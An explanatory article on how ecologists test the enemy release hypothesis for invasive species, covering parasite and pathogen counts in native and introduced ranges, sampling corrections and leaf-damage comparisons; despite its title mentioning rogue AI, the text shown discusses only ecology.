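# Testing whether invasive species succeed by escaping their natural enemies, and what the results imply for rogue AI

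## What the enemy release hypothesis claims and what a test must show

People carry plants and animals to new regions, some deliberately, as crops, pets and garden flowers, and some by accident, in soil, cargo and ships' ballast water. A species that now breeds in a region where people brought it is an introduced species. Ecologists call the region it came from its native range and the new region its introduced range. Most introduced species stay scarce or do no noticeable harm. The few that spread widely or cause damage are invasive species, and many of these reach much higher densities in their introduced range than in their native range.

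The enemy release hypothesis is one proposed explanation for that difference. Every species has natural enemies, such as parasites, pathogens, herbivores and predators. Some are specialists, which attack one species or a few close relatives, like a rust fungus that grows on a single kind of thistle. Others are generalists, like slugs, which eat the seedlings of many plants. A species may arrive in a new region without the enemies that limited its population at home, and according to the hypothesis, its population then grows. Specialists are the most likely to be missing, since generalists can live on other hosts and may already be present in the new region.

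In *Hypothesis Description*, Heger, Jeschke and colleagues trace the idea to the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung. He wrote in 1915 that newly introduced plants usually spread because their natural competitors are missing, and often certain enemies as well, so enemies were secondary in his account. Most ecologists cite the 2002 version by Keane and Crawley, who predicted that a plant reaching a new region should experience "a decrease in regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies" and so become more abundant and widespread. (Regulation here means holding a population below the size it would otherwise reach.) A broader definition from 2012 covers animals as well as plants and names the "absence" of enemies as a cause of invasion success.

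Heger and colleagues object to the word "absence" because introduced species are rarely free of enemies altogether. Taken literally, the word would let a single enemy refute the hypothesis. Their revised definition is "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." Pressure combines the number of enemy species, the number of individuals of each, and the harm each individual does. The 2012 wording used "is a cause of", and the same group's preprint, *The Enemy Release Hypothesis* (2023), used "positively affects". They settled on "contributes to" mainly because it fits a standard vocabulary for machine-readable claims. Even a small contribution from reduced enemy pressure would satisfy this definition, so a useful test has to report how large the contribution is as well as whether there is one.

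### Where the argument can break

Heger and colleagues list 38 reviews and meta-analyses of the hypothesis and eleven formal variants of it. Two are only comparisons, such as the claim that an invasive species has fewer enemies abroad than at home. The other nine are causal. A comparison can be true even if every causal claim built on it is false, so it helps to split the argument into five links: control by enemies at home, loss of those enemies abroad, no replacement by new enemies, better performance, and invasiveness.

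Control at home means that enemies limit the species in its native range. If drought or crowding limits it there, losing its enemies changes little. The review *Enemy escape* treats control at home as a core assumption of the hypothesis and concludes that enemies regulate many species at many times, though not all. In long-running counts of insects, signs of regulation appeared in 69% of 94 aphid species and 29% of 263 moth species. These figures rose to 84% and 57% when the analysts dropped series shorter than twenty years. This evidence is indirect, because competition for food within a species would produce the same signs. The strength of control also differs between kinds of organism. On average, removing enemies affects land plants less than marine species.

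The one way around this link is to save resources on defence. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, distinguish regulatory release, where the lost enemies had been directly holding the host down, from compensatory release, where the host was well defended but used resources to defend itself. A plant that no longer needs a resource-intensive toxin can put those resources into growth or seed. Part of that shift can happen within a plant's lifetime, and part takes generations, as selection removes the heavily defended types. This only works if defence uses a lot of resources; otherwise, a species can lose many enemies and gain nothing.

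Enemy loss means that the species has fewer enemy species, or suffers less attack, in the introduced range than in the native range. It is easy to confuse with enemy release, which requires that the introduced population grows, survives or spreads better because of the loss. Colautti and colleagues draw the same line in slightly different words, and complain that researchers often report a shorter list of enemies as though it were a release. A simple formula shows what goes wrong:

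R = Σ(M × V) in the native range − Σ(M × V) in the introduced range

R is the release, M is the average abundance of one enemy species, V is the harm that enemy does to the host's performance, and each sum runs over all the enemy species in that range. The number of enemy species a plant loses does not show how much less harm it suffers. Suppose a plant has ten enemies at home, of which nine do 1 unit of harm each and the tenth does 30, for a total of 39. If the plant escapes only the nine, it loses 90% of its enemy species, but the total harm falls by 23%. If it escapes only the tenth, it loses 10% of its enemy species, and the total harm falls by 77%.

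The second sum in the formula accounts for new enemies, which can replace the ones left behind, and no replacement is the condition that they do not. According to *Enemy escape*, this requires that specialists already living in the introduced range switch to the newcomer rarely or slowly, and that generalists there be unable to keep its numbers down. Neither is guaranteed, because a newcomer has no evolved defence against the local enemies, and if it descends from a handful of founders, it may have lost some of the genetic variety that protects a population against disease. Colautti and colleagues suggest that some introduced species could therefore suffer more from enemies than they did at home, even with fewer enemy species. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail as local enemies adapt to a host that has become common.

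Better performance here means that lighter attack leads to a larger or faster-growing population. Researchers usually measure individual plants or animals, but a gain for individuals does not necessarily increase the population. Where a plant competes with its neighbours for scarce water or light, extra seeds may add few adults. On badly disturbed ground, a shortage of seeds may limit the population instead, in which case stronger competitors gain little.

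The remaining claim, invasiveness, is that release helps explain why this species became a problem when most introduced species did not. *Enemy escape* uses "invasive" more broadly, for any introduced species that builds up its numbers or expands its range, whether or not it does harm. Release also competes with other explanations, including a few in which the invader benefits from its enemies instead of from escaping them. American signal crayfish, for example, brought a fungal parasite to Europe that wiped out most native crayfish populations there.

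*Enemy escape* points out that explaining one particular species' success by enemy release requires every assumption of the hypothesis to be true of that species. As a general explanation, enemy release only requires the assumptions to hold often, so it allows for exceptions.

### How enemies get left behind

A species usually arrives as a small sample of its native population, and a small sample carries few parasites. If a parasite infects a fraction p of the native population, and n founders are drawn at random from that population, the chance that no founder carries the parasite is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a parasite that infects 5% of hosts, that chance is about 60% with ten founders and less than 1% with a hundred. Sampling therefore removes rare parasites, but Colautti and colleagues doubt that losing them helps the host much, because the most common enemies tend to do the most damage.

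Species also lose enemies during the journey. Infected animals are more likely to die on the way, and importers may pick out healthy-looking stock. Zebra mussels can travel as drifting larvae, which may lack the parasites that live on adults. Colautti and colleagues expect a bigger benefit from losing enemies at this stage, because the most harmful enemies are the most likely to stop their hosts from completing the trip.

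Some parasites arrive and then die out. An infection that passes directly from host to host persists only if each infected host infects, on average, at least one more before it dies or recovers. In a sparse founding population, hosts seldom meet, so the average drops below one and the infection disappears. Other parasites, such as flukes, need several host species to complete their life cycle and cannot establish where one of them is missing.

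Records seldom show which of these things happened, because hardly anyone examined the founders. New Zealand's introduced birds come closest to an exception. Historical sources give the number of birds released for most species, and MacLeod, Paterson and colleagues (2010), in *Parasites lost*, combined those numbers with old museum records of chewing lice from the same species in their native ranges. They drew simulated founding flocks of the true size from the museum records a thousand times, noted which lice each flock carried, and compared the results with the lice that live in New Zealand now.

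Of 64 louse species recorded on these birds in Britain and Ireland, 62% are absent from New Zealand. The team estimates that about 5% of the 64 "missed the boat", meaning that no founder carried them. Another 31% "sank with the boat", because every bird species they lived on failed to establish. About 27% were "lost overboard", meaning that they set out on a bird that did establish but vanished anyway. Only the birds that established matter for enemy release. Those birds had 41 louse species at home and lost about two in five. The estimated chance that one of their louse species had missed the boat was 0.1%.

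So chance sampling of founders accounts for almost none of the loss in this case. It probably matters more elsewhere, because many of the New Zealand flocks were large (704 skylarks, 701 starlings), and a species that arrives as a dozen individuals will leave far more of its parasites behind. If the importers chose unusually healthy birds, the estimate of chance sampling's effect is also too low. The data cannot separate lice that died at sea from lice that died after landing.

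The lice's survival partly fits the idea of broken transmission. Lice survived better on larger birds, which live longer, and, in the British and Irish data, on birds released in greater numbers. But the more mobile group of lice survived worse, contrary to the team's expectation. The team suggests that a louse that leaves its bird has little chance of finding another when birds are few.

### Comparing ranges and comparing neighbours

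Tests of the hypothesis use two basic comparisons. A biogeographic comparison measures one species in both its native and its introduced range. A community comparison measures an introduced species and native species within the introduced range, often choosing close relatives to keep other differences small.

A biogeographic comparison that only counts enemies or scores damage tests whether a species has lost enemies. It also gives a first indication of whether new enemies have replaced the old ones, because the count abroad includes any new ones. It does not test whether enemies control the species at home. That requires an exclusion experiment, in which researchers remove enemies with cages, pesticide or drugs and measure how much better the host does. To be informative, the experiment needs to run in both ranges. If removal helps a great deal at home and hardly at all abroad, enemies hold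 the species back at home but no longer do so abroad. If removal helps little in either range, enemies were not controlling the species at home, however many it lost.

*Does enemy loss cause release?* used this design on a gall-forming insect, excluding its parasitoids (insects whose larvae kill the host they feed on) at several sites in each range. Such experiments are scarce and usually test one kind of enemy at a time. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* tested the effects of insects and soil organisms on two invasive plants in both ranges, and describes comparable work as very rare.

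A community comparison tests whether an introduced species has an advantage over its competitors, which a biogeographic comparison does not. A plant can lose half its enemies and still be no better off than neighbours that had few to begin with. But an introduced plant that suffers less damage than its neighbours has not necessarily escaped its enemies. It may be tough, and insects may have left it alone in its native range too. Colautti and colleagues noticed that biogeographic studies mostly supported the hypothesis and community studies mostly did not. Both results can be right, since the two designs measure different things.

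Neither comparison can show whether enemy loss explains invasiveness if the only introduced species it includes are invasive. Nearly every introduced species passes through the same filters on the way, so nearly all of them, including the harmless ones, should show some enemy loss. Finding it in an invasive weed is therefore weak evidence that it made the weed invasive. A proper test needs harmless introduced species as controls, as in the common gardens of *Data from: No release for the wicked* (2016), where researchers planted invasive, harmless introduced and native plants together. Colautti and colleagues propose another option, which is to compare introduced populations of one species that differ in abundance and check whether the denser populations are attacked less.

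Biological control is the practice of releasing an enemy from a pest's native range to suppress the pest. Colautti and colleagues are not persuaded that its successes show the enemy's absence caused the outbreak. Between 40% and 80% of released agents fail to control their target. The successes are ambiguous too, because a released agent is itself an introduced species that may have left its own enemies behind, and it may suppress the pest more than it did at home.

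| Link | What to measure | Design that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Control at home | Growth or numbers with and without enemies, in the native range | Exclusion experiment in the native range |
| Enemy loss | Number of enemy species, share of hosts infected, damage | Biogeographic comparison |
| No replacement | Total enemy pressure in the introduced range, new enemies included | Biogeographic comparison for pressure relative to home; community comparison for pressure relative to neighbours |
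| Better performance | Survival, reproduction and population growth with and without enemies | Exclusion experiments in both ranges |
| Invasiveness | Release set against abundance, spread or harm | Invasive species compared with harmless introduced ones, or dense populations with sparse ones |

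## Counting enemy species in both ranges and correcting the count

The most direct test of enemy loss is to compare the enemies recorded on a species in its native range with those recorded in its introduced range. Before 2003, ecologists had done this one group at a time, for birds, plant-eating insects and fish. In February of that year, the journal *Nature* published two much broader studies, one on the parasites of animals and one on the diseases of plants.

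### Sixteen parasites at home, about seven abroad

Mark Torchin, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the animal study. He and four colleagues compared the parasites of 26 introduced species in both ranges, including molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. In its announcement of the results, UCSB reports that the team chose the species at random. It also quotes Torchin's summary: an average animal has 16 parasites at home, brings fewer than 3 of them to a new region, and acquires about 4 there. (He is counting parasite species, not individual parasites.)

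The study's best-known claim, that introduced populations have about half as many parasite species as native ones, comes from these numbers. Three old parasites and four new ones make seven, which is 44% of sixteen. Before the gains are counted, the loss is much larger, at least 13 of the 16 species, or 81%. The four new parasites replace less than a third of those 13. Torchin attributes the small gain to a poor match between parasites in the new region and a host that is new to them.

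Individual species can be far from the average. Introduced black rats kept 38% of their native parasites, about twice the usual share, possibly because people brought rats to the same places repeatedly. Repeated introductions would have given the parasites more chances to arrive, and later arrivals would have joined an established rat population in which an infection could spread.

Torchin's team also compared prevalence, the percentage of hosts that carry a parasite. Average prevalence in introduced populations was less than half that in native populations. Most of the drop came from parasite species that were missing altogether, and much less came from lower infection rates among the parasites that remained. The prevalence result therefore adds little independent evidence of enemy loss beyond the species count, and any error in the count also affects it.

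### Fungi and viruses on 473 European plants

*Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (Mitchell and Power, 2003) compared the diseases of 473 plant species that are native to Europe and naturalized in the United States, meaning that they survive there in wild populations. A follow-up study, *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010), describes the method. Mitchell and Power picked the plants at random from all the flowering plants that met these criteria, so the sample includes harmless species as well as weeds. They then counted the viruses and three kinds of fungi (rusts, smuts and powdery mildews) reported on each plant in its native and introduced ranges, mostly using online databases. These fungi feed on living leaves, stems and flowers, and most of them cannot live without a host.

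Mitchell and Power found that plant species had, on average, 84% fewer fungus species and 24% fewer virus species in the United States than in Europe. The virus figure is based on very small numbers. Each plant species averaged only about half a recorded virus species in Europe, so a 24% reduction is one fewer virus species for every eight or nine plant species. Fungi may show the bigger drop because they tend to be more specialized than viruses.

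Some accounts of the same data report that the plants escaped over 90% of their fungi and viruses, which seems to contradict the 84% and 24% figures. The figures differ mainly because the higher one counts the European pathogens that are absent from the plant in the United States, while the lower ones compare total pathogens, including those the plant has gained there. A breakdown of the data shows that the two measures can differ widely, and the animal study has the same gap.

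| Hosts and enemies | Enemy species per host at home | Share left behind | New species, as a share of those left behind | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 animals, parasites | 16 | at least 81% | about 30% | about 56% |
| 401 non-crop plants, fungi | 3.1 | 98% | 7% | 90% |
| 72 crop plants, fungi | 6.1 | 85% | 25% | 64% |
| 473 plants, viruses | 0.49 | 45% | 45% | 24% |

These rounded averages give a loss of about 95% for fungi alone and 89% for fungi and viruses together. "Over 90%" is slightly high for the two combined, though it may come from unrounded data or a different way of averaging. The net reduction matters more for enemy release, because a rust acquired in the new range can harm a plant as much as one from its original range. The share left behind mainly shows how completely a species loses its original enemies when it moves.

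Unlike the animal study, Mitchell and Power also related these losses to harm. Invasive plants that had lost more of their pathogens were more widely reported as harmful, both on farms and in natural areas. Agricultural weeds that had gained more new pathogens in the United States were noxious over a smaller area. Mitchell and Power interpreted this second result as support for biotic resistance, in which species already living in the introduced range suppress a newcomer.

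The correlation is more convincing because the most obvious bias works against it. Plant pathologists pay more attention to notorious weeds and find more diseases on them, which makes these weeds look less released from their pathogens. Widespread weeds also meet more pathogens, which has the same effect. But another bias could help produce the correlation. Crop plants lose a smaller share of their fungi than other plants, as the table shows, and people may be slower to call a plant a pest if they grow it on purpose. Crop use alone could therefore link low release to low reported harm, unless the analysis accounts for it. Nobody removed pathogens in this study, so it cannot show that losing them caused the harm. A later test on North American plants in Europe found that release from fungi did not explain how widely the plants had spread.

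### Parasites that nobody has found yet

A parasite gets onto a list only if someone examines enough hosts to find it. The chance that a survey misses it is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as the chance that founders leave a parasite behind, where p is the fraction of hosts infected and n is now the number of hosts examined. If a parasite infects 1% of hosts, a survey of 100 hosts misses it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and a survey of 1,000 hosts misses it about once in 23,000 surveys. Examining about 300 hosts gives a 95% chance of finding it.

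Unequal surveys can therefore make a species appear to have lost enemies when it hasn't. Suppose a fish has 16 parasite species, of which six infect 30% of hosts and ten infect 1%, and it takes all of them to a new continent at the same rates. Biologists examine 1,000 fish at home and almost certainly find all 16. If they examine only 30 fish abroad, they can expect to find the six common parasites and two or three of the rare ones. The fish would appear to have lost nearly half its parasites, about as many as in Torchin's headline result.

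Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that biologists sample hosts at random from the whole population and recognise every parasite they see. But infections cluster, so biologists learn less from a hundred fish from one pond than from one fish from each of a hundred ponds.

Research effort is often very uneven between ranges. Colautti and colleagues cite a check by Torchin's team of 26 randomly chosen studies of parasites in rats, mosquitofish and rabbits, all of which people have spread around the world. Only five of the studies dealt with the introduced ranges. Uneven effort also affects comparisons that don't involve introduced species. Biologists have recorded fewer parasite species on marine fish around New Zealand than around Canada. There is no obvious biological reason for the difference, and the most likely explanation is that too few people have looked in New Zealand.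 By one estimate, collecting and naming the parasitic worms of the world's vertebrates would take centuries at the current pace, and a disproportionate share of the missing species are small parasites of small hosts in poorly studied countries.

Torchin's team corrected for uneven survey effort by comparing the average number of parasite species per population instead of the total for each range. Each new survey can add species to a range's total but never remove them. If biologists have surveyed twenty populations at home and two abroad, the home total will be higher even if every population carries the same number of parasites. The average does not grow with the number of populations surveyed. Without averaging, the cane toad may seem to have escaped more parasites than it has. Biologists have reported 59 species of parasitic worm from its native range and 16 from Australia, but 59 is a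 total for the whole native range, and a toad population there may carry far fewer. Averaging still needs a separate correction if surveys at home examine more hosts per population than surveys abroad, because they will find more of the rare parasites.

The plant databases record diseases by region, so the 2010 follow-up had to use a cruder measure of search effort. Mitchell and colleagues counted the publications that cited each plant in each range. Including that count in all their models made the models fit the data considerably better, but the main results stayed the same. Citations are an imperfect measure of search effort because researchers can write often about a plant's chemistry or its value as fodder without anyone having checked it for smut fungi.

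*A comparison of diversity estimators applied to a database of host–parasite associations* points out that most statistical methods for estimating how many species a survey missed assume that researchers sampled every site at random and in the same way. Databases built from published studies usually break that assumption because the studies had different aims and methods. To see which corrections still work, the study tested seven methods on artificial datasets modelled on a large database of mammal parasites. Biologists also regularly use published checklists to compare parasite numbers between hosts. In *Missing links*, Poulin, Besson and colleagues (2015) warn that these lists are useful only if they include nearly all of a host's parasites, and that correction methods cannot make up for a list that omits most of them.

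It is better to collect new data the same way everywhere. *Diversity, Loss, and Gain of Malaria Parasites in a Globally Invasive Bird* tested blood from 1,820 house sparrows at 58 places on six continents for DNA of malaria parasites and their relatives, then examined the positive samples under a microscope to identify the species. Sparrows in the colonized regions had fewer kinds of parasite, and a smaller share of the birds carried any. In North and South America, the sparrows had lost the parasites of their native range and picked up local generalists instead. This is good evidence that the loss is real for this group of parasites, because it cannot be explained by some regions having been studied more than others. The study did not cover the worms, mites, lice and viruses that sparrows also carry.

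### Comparing with the population the founders came from

Even a complete list of the parasites in a host's native range can mislead. Parasites are not spread evenly over that range, and founders usually come from one part of it, so the list includes parasites that the founders could never have carried. Colautti and colleagues argue that the proper comparison is with the source population, meaning the population or populations that supplied the founders.

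The error can be large. For example, a bird's native range might have five regions, with four parasite species that occur in all five and six more that are unique to each region. A bird population in any one region then has 10 parasite species, while the list for the whole range has 34. If settlers ship birds from one region and all 10 parasites survive, a comparison with the whole range would show a loss of 71%, even though the introduced birds have as many parasite species as the population they came from.

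Published records showed fewer species of parasitic worms in European starlings in North America than in Eurasia, and ecologists had taken this as support for enemy release. But the founding birds were probably not a random sample of all Eurasian starlings. When Colautti and others allowed for this, they found no evidence that the North American birds had fewer worm species than expected. The result concerns one host and one group of parasites, and failing to detect a loss does not prove there was none. Still, the case shows that an apparent loss can disappear when the baseline changes.

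This problem affects Torchin's averages less than a whole-range list, because an average describes a typical native population. For the imaginary bird, the average would be 10, the correct count. The average would still mislead if the founders came from an unusual population, such as one at the edge of the range with few parasites.

New Zealand's birds and their chewing lice allow a direct look at how much the baseline matters. MacLeod and colleagues ran their analysis twice, once with lice recorded anywhere in the birds' ranges outside New Zealand, and once with lice from Britain and Ireland only, where most of the founders came from. The worldwide records list 109 louse species, of which 76 are absent from New Zealand, compared with 40 of the 64 British and Irish species. The number of missing species falls by almost half, but the percentage moves much less, from 70% to 62%. For the birds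 that established, the two percentages are nearly identical, at 43% and 41%. (Part of the difference in the totals has nothing to do with the baseline, since the worldwide set covers 45 bird species and the other set only 31.)

So the correction that eliminated the starling's apparent loss of parasites barely changed the estimated loss of lice. This may be partly because most of the established birds came from a well-defined place, where their lice are much like those they carry elsewhere. The team also compared England with Scotland as possible sources and found no clear difference in the chance that a louse species would be absent from the founding birds. The source population would matter more for a host whose parasites vary more from place to place.

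### Never on board, or dead on arrival

Limiting the native-range list to the source population excludes parasites that the founders could not have met. Some of the parasites that remain on the list were absent from the founders by chance, and others arrived and died out. Comparing the two ranges' lists does not show which happened, although a parasite that arrived and died out is more likely to have been common in the source population than one that never arrived.

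Using simulated flocks and the British and Irish records, MacLeod and colleagues found that nearly all the lice now missing from established birds had set out with their hosts. The estimated chance that a louse was absent from the founders of these birds is 0.1% with those records, but about 5% with worldwide records. The team attributes the gap to lice with small ranges, which could not have been on a bird caught in Britain. A baseline that includes such lice therefore inflates the apparent loss and overstates the role of chance.

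The team estimated the share of lice that died out by subtraction. From the total, they subtracted the share absent from the founders, the share whose hosts all failed, and the share now known from New Zealand. They inferred that the rest had arrived on a successful bird and then died out, but this remainder would also include any louse that lives in New Zealand undetected. To reduce this risk, the team chose a kind of parasite that is relatively easy to find, and added their own survey of 404 birds from 15 species to the museum and published records. They could still have missed a rare louse on a rarely examined bird.

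Most of the data from the native range come from the notebooks of one collector, Richard Meinertzhagen, who recorded lice on 2,741 of the birds in the early and mid twentieth century. Ornithologists have since exposed some of his bird specimens as fraudulent. MacLeod and colleagues consider the risk to their data negligible because the known frauds mainly involve rare birds in unlikely places, whereas they used fairly common birds with well-known ranges and could check many of his louse records against specimens. They also excluded bird species with fewer than ten examined individuals. That minimum is low, because a louse that lives on 5% of a species' birds has a 60% chance of being missed in a sample of ten. A louse that Meinertzhagen missed would not count as lost even if it had died out, so gaps in the native records make the loss look smaller.

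The level of identification also affects how much enemy loss a study finds. Many of Meinertzhagen's lice could only be identified to genus (a group of closely related species), so the team repeated its analysis at that level. On the established birds, only 15% of genera are missing from New Zealand, compared with about 42% of species. A genus survives if any of its species does, and many genera live on several kinds of bird. Counting by genus or family therefore shows less loss than counting by species, even on the same hosts. If a study identifies parasites more precisely in the native range than in the new one, the loss it finds will be partly due to that difference.

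### Time and area

Introduced species gain enemies over time and as they spread, so the count also depends on its timing. Mitchell and colleagues measured this for the 124 of the 473 plants for which they could find the necessary details. They estimated when each plant reached North America, how large an area it occupied in the United States, and whether people had grown it as a crop. Plants introduced 400 years ago had about six times as many fungi and viruses as plants introduced 40 years ago. The most widespread plants had 21 times as many as those with the smallest ranges, and plants with a history of farm use had more than five times as many as the rest. The first two figures are predictions from a statistical model that compares plants introduced at different times, using data from one moment, and does not follow any plant through time.

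These differences are large enough to distort a comparison between two introduced plants. A recent arrival will look much more released than a plant that colonists brought in the 1600s, even if the two are equally vulnerable to disease. Time affects the proportion of pathogens lost as well as the number. Measured as a share of European pathogens, release in the longest-established plants was only about a third of that in the newest ones. The problem also occurs in animals. Among five introduced populations of the European green crab, time since introduction accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of parasite species.

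Range size can bias the result in either direction. Widespread hosts generally have more enemy species, because they live alongside more potential sources of infection. If a plant occupies a small part of the United States and most of Europe, it will have fewer American pathogens for that reason alone. But a very successful invader may occupy a huge area and have picked up many pathogens there, which makes it look less released from its enemies than a harmless plant that never spread beyond one state. Among the 473 plants, the number of pathogens rose with range size on both continents, but plants still had fewer in the United States than in Europe at a given range size, so smaller ranges do not explain the whole loss.

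Time and area are often correlated, since older arrivals have had longer to spread. They happened to be unrelated in this sample, so the researchers could estimate their effects separately. The researchers also found no sign that closely related plants tended to have similar numbers of pathogens, which would have made them less independent as evidence. Height, leaf type and tolerance of poor soil could all affect how easily a plant becomes infected, but they explained little about the count in the United States, far less than where and when people had grown the plant.

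Even with their corrections, the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in the proportion of pathogens that plants lost (the correlation between predicted and actual proportions was 0.45). The age effect may also reflect the period in which a plant arrived, since ships carried different goods in 1650 and in 1960, and perhaps different amounts of diseased plant material. But age cannot account for the general pattern of enemy loss, because even the oldest introductions, after about 400 years, still had 60% fewer recorded pathogens in the United States than in Europe.

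### What a corrected count can establish

Enemy loss still appears after these corrections in most of the cases where researchers have applied them. Sparrows tested in the same way on six continents carried fewer malaria parasites in the regions they had colonized. About two in five louse species disappeared from birds established in New Zealand, even when the comparison used British and Irish lice. European plants had fewer recorded diseases in the United States after researchers adjusted for range size. Starlings are the clearest exception. The size of the loss is less certain, because some of the largest percentages leave out newly gained enemies, are based on a list from the whole native range, or come from regions where few people have searched.

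A sound count compares the introduced population with its source population, where historical records or genetics can identify the source. It examines similar numbers of hosts in both ranges, identifies enemies to the same taxonomic level, and includes enemies acquired in the introduced range. It should also report how long the host has been in that range and how widely it has spread. Such a count can show that an introduced population has fewer enemy species than its source, but it gives little information about how heavily those enemies attack. Bladder campion, a European wildflower that people brought to North America, has the same smut fungus in both ranges, so a species list shows no loss. But one survey found the fungus in 36% of native populations and only 8% of introduced ones.

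A shorter list of enemy species doesn't mean that the host grows better. Researchers counted 90% fewer species of harmful soil roundworm on European beachgrass in California than in the Netherlands, and a third fewer species of root fungus. But Colautti and colleagues note that when researchers sterilized the soil to remove its organisms, they found no sign that having fewer of these species had improved the grass's germination, survival or growth. Mitchell and colleagues caution that their own results also cover only the number of pathogen species in a region, not the harm those pathogens do. To find out whether losing enemies matters, researchers have to measure the damage on the plants and animals themselves.

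## Measuring how much damage enemies do, at home and beside native neighbours

Some invasive plants in Europe now have communities of plant-eaters much like those on native plants, according to an analysis of more than 127,000 feeding records described in the news report *Non-native plants aren't staying invisible to enemies anymore*. Like any count of enemy species, these records do not show how heavily the enemies attack. To find that out, researchers measure the percentage of leaf area that plants lose, the share of animals that carry a parasite, or the number of parasites per animal.

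### What a damage score includes

Most surveys score leaf damage by eye. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method. The observer mentally divides a leaf into quarters, pictures all the damage gathered in one place, and estimates what percentage of the leaf it would cover. Each estimate takes about ten seconds, so one person can score thousands of leaves. Xirocostas made every estimate in the study, after training on images of leaves with known damage. Digital measurements of a subsample agreed with the estimates to within 1%.

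Other surveys record the share of leaves with any damage. The two scores are not interchangeable, because a plant with a pinhole in every leaf scores 100% by this method and perhaps 1% by the other. Both methods miss completely eaten leaves and damage to roots or seeds.

A plant with little insect damage can still have a lot of disease. In one invasive plant and a native relative, defences against different enemies varied differently with latitude, according to the Journal of Ecology Blog's *Defense against multiple enemies changes differently across latitudes in an invasive plant* (2026). Resistance to a common leaf fungus, for example, did not vary with latitude in either species. A study that measures only one kind of damage therefore doesn't test whether a plant has escaped its other enemies.

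Host populations with the same parasite prevalence can differ greatly in how many parasites each host carries. Suppose half the fish in each of two lakes carry parasites, but infected fish have one parasite each in the first lake and twenty each in the second. Prevalence is 50% in both lakes, but the average number of parasites per fish is 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second.

### Seven times more leaf damage at home

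Xirocostas and colleagues measured damage on 16 non-woody plants that are native to Europe and widespread in south-eastern Australia. They visited five places in Europe, from Madrid to Tartu in Estonia, and seven in Australia, from Brisbane to Hobart, during each range's main growing season in 2019. At each place they aimed to score ten leaves on each of at least twelve plants of every species they could find, choosing the plants by walking in random directions. They left out species that Australia was already controlling with introduced enemies, because damage from those enemies would make the plants look less released from their natural enemies than they had been. The final dataset has 11,600 estimates of leaf damage.

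On average, the plants had 6.55 times as much damage in Europe as in Australia. The size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 times, but even the low end means more damage in Europe. All 16 species tended to have more damage at home, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them individually.

The team then tested whether time since introduction, the area the plant occupies in Australia, temperature, rainfall, humidity or elevation predicted which plants escape the most damage, and none did. *Friends and foe*, the thesis that includes this work, adds that leaf palatability did not explain the pattern either. By contrast, the counts of fungi and viruses on European plants in the United States rose steeply with time and range size. Perhaps insects and pathogens accumulate differently, or perhaps a plant can gain many enemy species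 without losing much more leaf.

With 16 species, the study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, because a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would not reach statistical significance. All the plants had been in Australia for more than a century, so the study could not compare old arrivals with new ones. An earlier pooled analysis, which Xirocostas and colleagues cite, found the strongest release in plants introduced less than 50 years ago, and roughly home levels of damage in plants introduced 50 to 200 years ago. The Australian plants do not fit that pattern, since they still had far less damage than in Europe.

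A more serious limitation is that the team did not measure any native plants for comparison. If plants in south-eastern Australia generally lose less leaf to insects than plants in Europe, or if insects were scarce there in 2019, the introduced plants would show low damage even if they had left no particular enemy behind. The climate results make it less likely that climate caused such a difference. Garcia (2025), in *Insect herbivory and leaf defensive traits in native and non-native populations*, similarly found that the physical conditions analysed did not account for the differences in insect damage and leaf defences between native and introduced populations of a Canary Islands plant that has spread to new islands. But two regions might differ in their insects for reasons other than climate.

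### When the two comparisons disagree

Suppose a plant loses 20% of its leaf area in its native range and 6% in its introduced range. It has escaped 70% of its damage, because 14 of the original 20 percentage points are gone. If the native plants beside it also lose 6%, however, it has no advantage over them. The biogeographic and community comparisons use the same figure for damage abroad, but divide it by different things:

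escape = 1 − (damage abroad ÷ damage at home)

advantage = 1 − (damage abroad ÷ damage to native neighbours)

The table applies both formulas to four imaginary plants.

| Plant | Leaf lost at home | Leaf lost abroad | Leaf lost by native neighbours abroad | Escape | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% | 6% | 70% | none |
| B | 20% | 6% | 12% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 6% | 3% | 70% | negative: twice the neighbours' damage |
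| D | 6% | 6% | 20% | none | 70% |

A biogeographic comparison would give the same result for A, B and C, although their positions among their neighbours differ completely. A community comparison would identify D as the most released, although D has not escaped any enemies and insects dislike it everywhere. Cases like these could produce the conflicting results that Colautti and colleagues noticed.

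Escape can help explain why a species does better abroad than at home, while advantage can help explain why it displaces native plants. But the same amount of damage can harm some plants less than others, because some regrow faster after an attack. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* reports that introduced plants became dominant in a large experiment with artificial plant communities, even though they accumulated herbivores and shared them with native plants.

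Plant A's situation could arise in several ways. The plant may have changed to resemble its neighbours. *Joining the locals* found that invasive plants' leaf defences had shifted to match those of native neighbours. Or the new region may have fewer herbivores altogether, and testing this requires a fourth measurement, the damage to native neighbours in the plant's original home. If those neighbours also lose 20%, then plants in general lose less leaf in the new region, and plant A's escape has little to do with its own enemies. If they lose only 6%, then plant A suffered more than three times as much damage as its neighbours at home and now suffers the same amount as its neighbours, which would be good evidence that it left some of its own enemies behind.

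### Introduced plants against native plants

Botanic gardens make it easy to compare many introduced and native plants, because hundreds of species grow within reach of the same insects. *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants* (Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 2,752 species in 15 European gardens, from Switzerland to Norway. The gardens had scored damage in different ways, so the team estimated the difference between introduced and native plants within each garden and combined the estimates. They analysed only chewing damage, and allowed for plant height and how closely the species were related.

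Introduced plants had less damage than native ones overall. The evidence was strong in four gardens and weaker in another four, and no garden showed the opposite. The result hardly changed when the team excluded all introduced species native to other parts of Europe, whose usual insects might live nearby.

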